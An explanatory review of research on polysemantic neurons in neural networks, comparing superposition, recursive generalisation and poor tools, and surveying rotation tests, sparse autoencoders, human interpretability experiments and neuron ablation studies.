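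The researchers then used this observation to make networks more monosemantic. They lowered all the biases by 1 at the start, so that no neuron fired, and let a mild pull towards zero raise them until the network could start learning. These networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate the researchers tried, and had a slightly lower error.

So a neuron can be mixed even when the network didn't need to mix features. But this result depends on having enough neurons and rare enough features. When Jermyn and colleagues made features so frequent that a typical input contained more than 64 of them, the neurons became more mixed. On a second task, calculating absolute values, a negative starting bias alone wasn't enough.

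Even the cleanest networks kept roughly 64 neurons that responded to most of the features. The researchers found that together these neurons mainly compute a simple linear function that adjusts how confident the network is in its output. Their top-activating examples would look random, and a search for a shared theme would fail, because the neurons adjust confidence rather than detect any particular feature.

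### Where a language model might need superposition

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, layers pass information through a residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The stream has no activation function of its own. The neurons are in separate blocks called MLPs. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers, and they all write to the same 1,600 numbers per token, so the stream has much less space than the MLPs.

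In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives this as one reason to expect superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. Her only direct measurement comes from VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. That would be surprising if the MLPs contained many more features than neurons, but VPD may have merged some features or missed rare ones.

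If Linsefors is right, the toy model could describe the residual stream well but the neurons poorly. Evidence for superposition in language models then wouldn't settle why a particular neuron seems to respond to several things.

The noise depends on how many things are active at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep on each token for their predictions to barely change. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. This fits Cammarata's view that larger models have narrower neurons. But at 21.5 per cent, the average neuron matters on about one token in five, which is far more than the 1 per cent in the triangle, and far from a neuron that fires only on "the 1%".

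### The case for recursive generalisation

Cammarata's account starts from how a neuron changes during training. His example neuron went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, because "diy" contains "iy" and is short for "do it yourself", but an observer who saw only the finished neuron could easily call it an arbitrary mixture.

Ordinary training could produce such a chain without any special mechanism for packing. When a neuron with activation a is already active on an input x, one training step changes its weights by

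Δw = −η · (∂L/∂a) · x

where L is the model's error and η the learning rate. If a higher activation would reduce the error, the weights move towards x, and the neuron will respond more strongly to similar inputs. Suppose the neuron's output raises the probability of words such as "shelf" and "paint", which is useful after "diy". It is also useful after "do it yourself". If the neuron is even slightly active there, training will strengthen the response. A new meaning attaches itself to a neuron whose effect already suits it, which explains why inputs that look different can share a neuron.

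Cammarata supports this with observations on image networks. He retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, picked out the least readable neurons, and followed them. Each had come to respond to neighbouring features as well. He also trained improved versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had several neurons for specific cars. Neurons in the small networks did not combine unrelated things.

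The size experiment is Cammarata's best evidence against superposition, because a shortage of neurons should force unrelated features together in a small network. But image classification may involve too few rare features to make superposition worthwhile at any of these sizes, and Cammarata himself judged the neurons to be readable.

Cammarata also re-examined the circuit in *Zoom In* that gave superposition its name, where a car signal seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. If the network had stored the car signal there for later use, some later neuron would have to combine those dog neurons to recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron does this, and he knows of no other published example. This doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, but it removes the example that persuaded many people, including Cammarata.

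The last layer of InceptionV1 is a less clear case. It became readable with a better architecture and no increase in size, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the only reason it was hard to read before. But this doesn't show that recursive generalisation was the reason, because changing the learning rate and starting biases was enough to make neurons in Jermyn's toy networks go from responding to several things to responding to one, also at a fixed size.

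### Poor tools and poor descriptions

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata lists five reasons why a neuron may lack a good explanation: bad tools, bad explanations made with those tools, bad learning by the network, recursive generalisation, and superposition. The first two are problems with how researchers study the neuron, not with the neuron itself.

Cammarata uses a neuron for the Titanic to show how a bad tool can mislead. His tool reported some unrelated functions for the neuron, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat". The tool examined only the text before each token, so its results left out what the neuron was helping to predict. If the tool had shown what came next, the neuron would have looked much more specific. The neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its range of meanings depends on how weak an activation the observer still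 counts.

A neuron may also seem to respond to several unrelated things because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. A reader's comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, examined by a researcher who knows little thermodynamics. The researcher might see melting ice, mixing gases and a cooling engine as unrelated, although a physicist would recognise the pattern. This explanation could be true of any neuron and fits any result, so it is weak support for the claim that a particular neuron represents a single concept unless someone states that concept and uses it to predict new activations.

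### Predictions that differ

The explanations are compatible with each other, and a large network could contain examples of all of them. For any one neuron, however, they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What shares a neuron | Order during training | With more neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Things that rarely occur together, related or not | More common or important things tend to come first | Less sharing |
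| Turned axes | Any mixture | No particular order | No change |
| Chance alignment | Random pairs | Both present from the start | Less sharing, but never none |
| Recursive generalisation | Related things, each close to an earlier one | One meaning, then its offshoots | Offshoots get their own neurons |
| Poor description | Only one thing | No real second meaning | No change |

The last column is little help in choosing between superposition and recursive generalisation, because both imply that larger networks will have cleaner neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found this in their toy networks, and Cammarata found it in InceptionV1. The two explanations differ in the kind of mixture they imply for small networks, and Cammarata inspected those mixtures himself without a blind comparison.

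Superposition could also make a neuron gain one meaning after another. In the versions of Jermyn's networks where some features were rarer than others, new monosemantic neurons kept appearing long after the error had stopped falling, because the network learned the rare features late. Under superposition, a neuron that already had a meaning could pick up a rare feature just as late. The order therefore supports recursive generalisation only if the new meaning is also closer to the old one than expected by chance. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, but his essay describes selected neurons, not a random sample followed from the start of training.

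Another test is how often a neuron's meanings occur together. Superposition causes the least interference between features that are never active on the same input, and Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often occurred together. In text, how often two meanings occur together depends on whether we count by token or by article. "Diy" and "do it yourself" seldom fall on the same token, but they often appear in the same article. The test favours superposition if a neuron's meanings share articles no more often than random pairs of equally common meanings do, and recursive generalisation if they share articles much more often.

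One could also train the same network again from different random weights. Cammarata describes superposition as a knot that the network could have folded in many almost equally good ways. If so, a second network should fold it differently, and cats might share a neuron with tulips instead of cars. But if cats and cars share a neuron because of a V shape, the pairing should recur. A recurring pairing would also be hard to explain by chance alignment.

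### Judging "related" without hindsight

None of these tests work if researchers can decide what counts as "related" after seeing what the finished neuron responds to. Chains are the most vulnerable, because a few reasonable steps can lead almost anywhere. "Iy" leads to "diy", "diy" to "paint", "paint" to "Picasso", and "Picasso" to "Guernica", his painting about the bombing of a Spanish town. A neuron that responds to both "iy" and the bombing would then count as a success. Researchers would need to limit the number of links in advance, or require evidence that the neuron went through each link during training.

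A stricter version of the test with mixed groups could use one group of people to describe the meanings and another to compare them. The first group describes each cluster of inputs separately, without knowing which neuron it came from. The second group judges whether pairs of these descriptions are related. Half of the pairs come from the same neuron and half from different neurons in the same layer, matched for how common the meanings are. If the judges call 150 of 200 same-neuron pairs related and 30 of 200 other pairs related, a neuron's meanings are related more often than chance would predict.

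For an image network, written descriptions could hide how the inputs are related. According to Head Topics, the V-shape neuron also fires for the nose of a bullet train. Few people would call "cat", "pool table" and "bullet train" related from the words alone, though they might see the likeness in outline drawings. The researchers would therefore have to choose the kind of likeness (meaning, shape or texture) before they looked at the neurons, and apply the same one to the comparison pairs. The activations of the layer just before the neuron wouldn't work as a measure, because the neuron responds to whatever produces a high weighted sum of those activations. All the inputs it responds to are therefore alike in that respect, whatever the cause.

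Predicting which meanings a neuron will gain would be a stronger test than judging them afterwards. Researchers could pause training halfway, pick 100 neurons at random, and describe what each one detects. After training finishes, someone else would list 20 candidate meanings for each neuron that has gained a new one. The list would contain the real addition and 19 meanings that other neurons gained, all equally common in the data. A third person, who sees only the halfway description and the list, would pick the most likely candidate. If all 100 neurons gained a meaning, guessing would get about 5 right, and superposition gives little reason to expect many more. Recursive generalisation should allow a much higher score, even for neurons whose final meanings look nothing alike.

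## Whether other directions are easier to interpret than neurons

A layer has far more directions than neurons, and the next layer can use any of them with the right weights. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the neurons are special among these directions. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and his coauthors reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them (quoted by Bau and colleagues). If that were true in general, we would learn little about a neuron from a clear theme in its top photographs, because a random combination would have a theme too.

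### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues tested the claim in 2017 on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The layer has 256 channels, and the test has these steps:

1. Record the activations of all 256 channels for every photograph in the labelled collection.
2. Draw a random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space. It replaces each channel with a weighted combination of all 256, and the new directions remain perpendicular to one another.
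3. Treat each new direction as if it were a channel, and look for the labelled concept that it matches best.
4. Count how many different concepts the 256 directions match.

The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased.

The rotation destroys no information. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, then

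g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ · Qf(x))

where Qᵀ undoes the rotation. A network that starts from the rotated activations and applies Qᵀ gives exactly the same answers as before. How well a network performs therefore doesn't determine how easily people can interpret its axes.

Random directions are hard to interpret because they mix each channel's signal with variation from all the others. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically gives each channel a weight of about 1/16. Suppose that one channel outputs 10 for lamps, and that each of the other 255 varies independently by about 1. In a random direction, the lamp adds only 10/16, or about 0.6, which is less than the combined variation of about 1 from the other channels.

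Szegedy's observation may still be correct for top-activating images. Photographs that look alike produce similar activations throughout a layer, so they have similar values in any direction. The few with the highest values may therefore share a theme even if the direction is random. Bau and colleagues used a harder test, in which a direction also had to match labelled regions across the whole collection. But their result only shows that neurons did better than random directions on this test. Other directions could do better than neurons, and a random rotation would almost certainly miss them.

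### What the ReLU has to do with it

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace the neurons' advantage to the ReLU. A transformation of a layer before the ReLU can be reproduced exactly by another transformation after it only if it reorders the neurons, multiplies them by positive numbers, or does both.

A rotation fails this test even with two neurons. The ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, 0) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the two points by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. No later step could produce these two different points from the single point (1, 0). Bau's rotation did no harm because it came after the ReLU. Without an activation function, any transformation that can be undone passes the test, so the neurons' axes are not special.

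Each block of a ResNet adds its result to its own input, and the ordinary ResNet-50 applies a ReLU to this sum. Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the rotation test on this network, on a version they trained without that ReLU, and on a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there.

| Network | Where they rotated the axes | ReLU on block outputs | Interpretable units as the rotation grows |
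|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Block output | Yes | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | Block output | No | About the same |
| Modified ResNet-50 | Convolutional layer inside a block | No | More |
| ConvNeXt | Block output | No | More |

In the last two rows, random directions matched concepts more often than neurons, the opposite of what Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet. However, the networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units, so the increase starts from a low level. The theory explains why neurons lose their advantage without the ReLU, but not why random directions do better.

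These results mean that a comparison between neurons and other directions applies only to the kind of layer tested. In a language model, the MLP neurons have an activation function and the residual stream doesn't, so directions that are easier to interpret than the axes of the residual stream may not be easier to interpret than the neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Instead of picking directions at random, one can search for a set, called a dictionary, that can rebuild a layer's activations from only a few directions at a time. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one at the AI company Anthropic. For a list of neuron activations x, it calculates how active each feature is:

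fᵢ = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)ᵢ

It then rebuilds the neuron activations from the features:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, W is a table of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average, over a large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalises the total activity of the features, with weight λ. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making the directions long and the feature activations tiny.

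Suppose that neurons A and B both output 3, that c is zero, and that λ is 0.1. The dictionary contains one direction for each neuron and a diagonal one, (0.71, 0.71). There are two simple ways to rebuild (3, 3) exactly:

| Active directions | Feature activations | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B separately | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The diagonal alone | 4.24 | 0 | 0.42 |

The penalty favours the single diagonal direction, but it also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate every feature. When only one direction is involved and its true strength is a, the loss is lowest when the estimated strength is a − λ/2. The diagonal feature would therefore be estimated at 4.19, and a feature with a true strength below 0.05 would be estimated as zero. With a larger λ, fewer features are active, but the autoencoder reconstructs the layer less accurately. The researcher has to choose both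 λ and the size of the dictionary.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer language model whose MLP has 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activations and mostly studied one with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired in 100 million examples and 292 almost never fired, which left 3,636 to analyse.

One feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25 per cent when the feature is barely active and 98 per cent at high activations. No neuron responds as specifically to Arabic. Across the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, only one example contained Arabic. The neuron whose activity is most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Bricken and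 colleagues also trained a second model from different random weights and found a feature in it whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature.

They picked this feature partly because a program can easily recognise Arabic letters. To judge more typical cases, one of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations and scored how confident, specific and consistent an explanation he could give. The median score for the features' activation ranges was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis.

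The gap is large, but it comes from a single rater, who had helped to develop the method. A second test used Anthropic's language model Claude, which wrote a description of each feature or neuron and then used it to predict which next tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The autoencoder had received no information about the predictions of the model under study, so this result also links the features to that model's behaviour.

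Cammarata could reply that a score of 0 reflects the tools of 2023 as much as the neurons. He also thinks that neurons in larger models respond to a narrower range of inputs, and the model in this study was tiny. The study therefore doesn't show how much features would outperform neurons in a large model examined with current tools.

The number of features that respond to one kind of text also depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three do: one mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, many more do. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that the model has a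 fixed set of very specific features, which small dictionaries merge, but they haven't found the dictionary size at which splitting stops.

### Missing curves and combinations of brain cells

Sparse autoencoders also revealed gaps in InceptionV1's curve neurons, the family of neurons that researchers had studied most closely. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders on the network's first five layers and tested the resulting features with drawings of curves at different angles. Some features matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to angles in between, for which no neuron existed, so studying the neurons one at a time could not have revealed them.

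Gorton also looked at neurons that seemed to mix patterns. Unit 376 in layer mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur feature. Unit 359 responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder represented it with two features for one curve each and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a mistake, and raising the penalty λ did make it weaker and the other two stronger. But changing the penalty changes how the autoencoder splits the neuron, so this doesn't show that the network itself represents the two curves separately.

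The paper describes itself as a very early report based on examples. In the layer with the curve detectors, the autoencoder covered only one of several parallel branches, and later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches. The new curve detectors are convincing as individual cases, but they don't show what share of InceptionV1's neurons a dictionary would improve on.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found directions more simply, by sorting images into groups that produced similar activations and taking the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each neuron and direction in an early layer of a ResNet-50, using a program to measure how similar its five top images were. The directions scored higher than both the layer's 256 neurons and the directions from a sparse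 autoencoder. Adding two neurons together usually made the top images less alike, but for some pairs they were more alike than for either neuron alone.

The same method worked on recordings from the brain. One dataset contained the responses of 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques to 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. Another covered 159 cells in an area that responds to faces. In both, directions that combined cells were easier to interpret than single cells. The researchers who collected the second dataset had concluded that individual cells encode interpretable features. Brain scans of eight people gave a similar result, although each unit in a scan already combines the activity of many cells.

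Part of this advantage comes from the method. When images are grouped by how similar their activations are, those nearest the centre of a group tend to look alike, whether or not the network or the brain uses that group. Klindt and colleagues found the same kind of gap in untrained networks. The similarity program was only a fair substitute for human judges, and agreed with them best in early layers.

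### Three experiments with people

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used human judgements to compare neurons and directions. They used the Tübingen task, with nine strongly activating photographs and nine contrasting ones as references. In the March 2026 version, they report three online experiments with 481 participants, 392 of whom passed the checks for attention and reasonable speed. Each participant judged 40 units, either all neurons or all dictionary directions.

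The researchers took 80 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16, and found a matching direction for every neuron:

1. Take the 300 photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. Record the activations of the neuron's whole layer on these photographs, and find ten directions that can approximately rebuild them.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest on the 300 photographs.
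4. Choose photographs that illustrate this direction from the 2,500 that activate the neuron most and the 400 that activate it least.

For the second step, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations by adding directions and never subtracting them. They preferred it to a sparse autoencoder because activations after a ReLU can't be negative, while an autoencoder's directions can point to places no activation could reach.

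The first experiment used the original task on ResNet-50. The researchers then noticed that if all the contrasting photographs showed monkeys, a participant could just pick the new photograph without a monkey. So in the second experiment, the researchers chose contrasting photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from the closest broader categories. The third experiment used this version of the task on VGG16.

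| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions | Difference | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points | 0.27 |
| 2: ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points | 0.42 |
| 3: VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points | 0.22 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The effect size in the last column is the reported test statistic (z = 3.12, 4.83 and 2.46) divided by the square root of the number of participants. By the usual convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. The directions were clearly easier to interpret, but people could often interpret the neurons too. After allowing for guesses, people in the second experiment knew the answer in 70 per cent of trials with directions and 52 per cent with neurons.

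The advantage grew with depth. Directions from later layers were easier to recognise than those from early ones, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The choice between neurons and directions also changed which network looked clearer. People did about equally well on the neurons of both networks, but better on ResNet-50's directions than on VGG16's. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 spreads its patterns over more neurons. They measured this with an index that is 1 for a direction along a single neuron and 0 for one with equal weights on every neuron in the layer:

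H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of neurons, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖d‖₂ is the length of the direction. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction with equal weights on 100 of them would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on 86 would score 0.45. The difference between the networks is therefore small, and the directions in both are far from single neurons. The index describes the directions that the factorisation found, so it is only indirect evidence of superposition.

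Colin and colleagues acknowledge that matching the categories only partly removed the shortcut, and that two networks are too few for general conclusions. Their way of matching directions to neurons can also leave out part of what a neuron does. If a neuron fires for cats, foxes and cars, and cats are the most common, the chosen direction might show nine cats. This makes the task easier but omits the neuron's response to cars. Describing everything the neuron does would take several of the ten directions. The experiments show that people recognise one dictionary direction more easily than one neuron, but not that a whole layer is easier to understand when described by directions.

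### Good scores on random networks

A dictionary can also score well on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in new passages.

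In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the trained version had a clearer lead. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing only in a control that represented each occurrence of a token with new random numbers.

Features from a random network probably score well because the network still responds to the word "nature" in roughly the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "nature", and a description of that feature will be accurate. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, and found a difference that the usual scores don't show. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, most features responded to only one token or a few.

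Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling their model's weights. Many of the features they then found responded to single tokens, and they couldn't make much sense of the others. So their main features reflect something the model learned. But a high score alone doesn't show this, so a study that reports scores for a dictionary should also report them for a random version of the same network.

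### How much overlap remains

If each dictionary feature matched one concept, different concepts should activate different features. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested this on Google's Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, using five collections of labelled text. For each label, such as "noun" or "verb", they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. To measure how much the lists overlapped, they divided the number of units on every list by the number on at least one.

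With four parts of speech as labels, the overlap was about 38 per cent for the original model and 18 per cent for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. Even an 18 per cent overlap means that about 37 of the 80 units on each list are on all four lists, if every unit is on either one list or all four. A dictionary with about 65,000 features had less overlap, but still some.

The same study also measured how differently a unit behaves for different labels. Its score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every label and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. These are the averages for Gemma:

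| Labels | Original model | About 16,000 features | About 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Kinds of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The features separate the labels better in every case, but far from perfectly. Some of the remaining overlap may be harmless. For example, a feature for text about cooking would fire on both "oven" and "bake", so it would count as shared between nouns and verbs even though it represents a single concept.

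The comparison also provides little evidence about neurons in the usual sense, because Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" for one number in a layer's hidden state. The hidden state has no activation function of its own that would favour its axes over other directions, so its axes are an easier baseline to beat than the neurons of an MLP.

They also tried to make the models lose one concept while keeping the others. When they weakened units only at activation levels typical of the concept, using features was more precise than using the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they weakened each unit according to how well its activation told the concept apart from the others, features were more precise in all 40. When they switched the most active units off completely, features were better in only 19 of 40. If each of those features had stood for the target concept alone, switching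 it off completely should have worked well too.

### What people can read and what the network uses

The rotation test showed that a direction's interpretability is separate from its role in the network, because rotation made the axes much harder to interpret without changing the network's answers. A dictionary might also supply directions that are easy to interpret but play no particular role in the network.

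Bricken and colleagues have some evidence that their features affect the model's output. When they set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they held a feature at a high value, the model produced text that matched it. They also replaced all the neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, or 94.5 per cent when the dictionary had 131,072 features. The missing part is a problem for a complete account, because the autoencoder may leave out the rare features that are hardest to find by other means.

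Colin and colleagues also tested whether the networks use these directions, by estimating how sensitive each network's label scores were to each direction and to its matching neuron. The two were about equally important in ResNet-50, and the directions were slightly more important in VGG16. This rules out directions that have no effect, but it doesn't show that the network treats a direction as a unit. Suppose that a label's score is A + B, where A and B are the outputs of two neurons, and both outputs are 3. By Colin and colleagues' measure, each neuron has an importance of 3 and the diagonal direction has an importance of 6, although the network only adds the two outputs together.

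Whether the combination itself matters depends on how later layers use it. If the score is A + B, removing A lowers it by 3 whether or not B is active. If a later neuron instead computes ReLU(A + B − 4), it outputs 2 when both are active and 0 when either is missing, so it detects the two together. A sparse autoencoder trained on A and B would find the same diagonal direction in both cases, because it is trained only on their activations, not on what the next layer does with them.

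## What happens when single neurons are removed or traced

Knowing what activates a neuron isn't enough to tell whether the rest of the network uses it. The invented neuron S, for example, fired for almost every cat, but removing it would change nothing. Researchers test for this directly with ablation, in which they fix a neuron's output at a constant value, run the network on its usual inputs, and measure how much the network's answers change.

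The constant is usually either zero or the neuron's average activation, and the choice affects how much damage the removal does. If a neuron outputs 5 on every input, it carries no information about the input, but later layers were trained with that 5 always present. Setting it to zero could do a lot of damage, while setting it to its average would do none. If a neuron instead outputs 10 on one photograph in ten and 0 on the rest, its average is 1. Setting it to zero affects only the one photograph, but setting it to 1 also gives later layers a small false signal on the other nine. This may be why *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that averages did more damage than zeros in a network that classifies small photographs.

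### How a backup hides a neuron's role

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" when the outputs of neurons A and B add up to more than 2. On a photograph of a cat, A, B and a third neuron, C, all output 3, but the sum doesn't include C.

| Neurons set to zero | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Cat |
| A | 3 | Cat |
| B | 3 | Cat |
| C | 6 | Cat |
| A and B | 0 | Not cat |

C is useless, but A and B each keep the label unchanged when the other is removed. Removing one neuron at a time and checking only the label would therefore make all three look useless. Checking the sum as well would reveal A's contribution here, because removing A lowers the sum from 6 to 3. But if the next layer used the larger of A and B instead of their sum, the result would be 3 with or without A, and this check would also miss A's contribution.

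### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons that respond mainly to one label matter more than others. They measured each neuron's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the label that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other labels. A neuron that averages 9 on the cat label and 1 on all the others scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to every label scores 0.

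They then removed neurons one at a time from three networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity had almost no relation to how much its removal hurt performance (a rank correlation of 0.095). In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428). Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were also no more important than others.

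Morcos and colleagues also compared 200 networks that had the same design and training photographs but different random starts and learning rates. The five that did best on new photographs withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels were especially fragile. A good network therefore seems to depend little on any one neuron. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying selective neurons, or using activation maximisation to find the input that activates a single neuron most, may be misleading.

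That warning goes further than their measurements, because they measured selectivity for labels, not concepts in general. A perfect curve detector would score close to 0, since cups, snakes and car wheels all contain curves. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to neurons that select for such features.

### Damage to particular classes

Removing a single neuron can sharply reduce a network's accuracy on one class while hardly changing its overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a neuron that responds to beds from the last convolutional layer, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds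 to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, whose overall figure averages over all the classes. Two invented neurons in a network with 100 equally common classes show the difference:

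| Neuron removed | Damage by class | Loss in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40 points in one class | 0.4 points |
| Unselective | 1 point in every class | 1 point |

Removing the unselective neuron lowers overall accuracy more than twice as much, but the selective neuron matters far more for recognising that one class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their AlexNet. Removing a more selective neuron lowered overall accuracy less, as in the earlier study, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

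Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because with 200 test photographs per class, some class will do badly by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one new direction at a time, and rotated back. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed real neurons, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

They also tested whether a neuron's apparent concept indicates what the network uses the neuron for. A simple classifier used each neuron's overlap with labelled concepts to predict which class removing that neuron would harm most. It was right for 39 per cent of neurons from two networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes. This is good evidence that many of these concept labels describe something the network uses, though most of the predictions were wrong.

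Removing groups of neurons did more damage than removing single ones. For each class, the researchers repeatedly removed the neuron whose loss reduced accuracy on that class the most. Accuracy fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. So the network spreads its evidence for a class over several neurons, though these make up only a small share of the layer.

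How widely a network spreads evidence across its neurons depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of a layer's channels during training, the finished network relied much less on any single channel, and fewer channels matched a concept. The network had to learn redundant channels, and individual neurons in the preceding layer became more important.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

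Ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network could have learned to do without such neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They added the average selectivity of the neurons to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

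A negative α discourages selective neurons, and a positive α encourages them. They trained 20 networks with different random starts for each setting. These are the averages for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

| Setting | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (α = 0) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Selectivity discouraged (α = −1) | 0.22 | 53.60% |
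| Selectivity strongly discouraged (α = −3) | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary training |

Accuracy declined when selectivity fell below 0.10. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting tested, to about 25 per cent at the strongest. Lowering selectivity did not improve the accuracy of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, but its selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2 points.

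A network could move its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them, where the penalty doesn't apply. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same at every setting, perhaps because those layers are so close to the labels.

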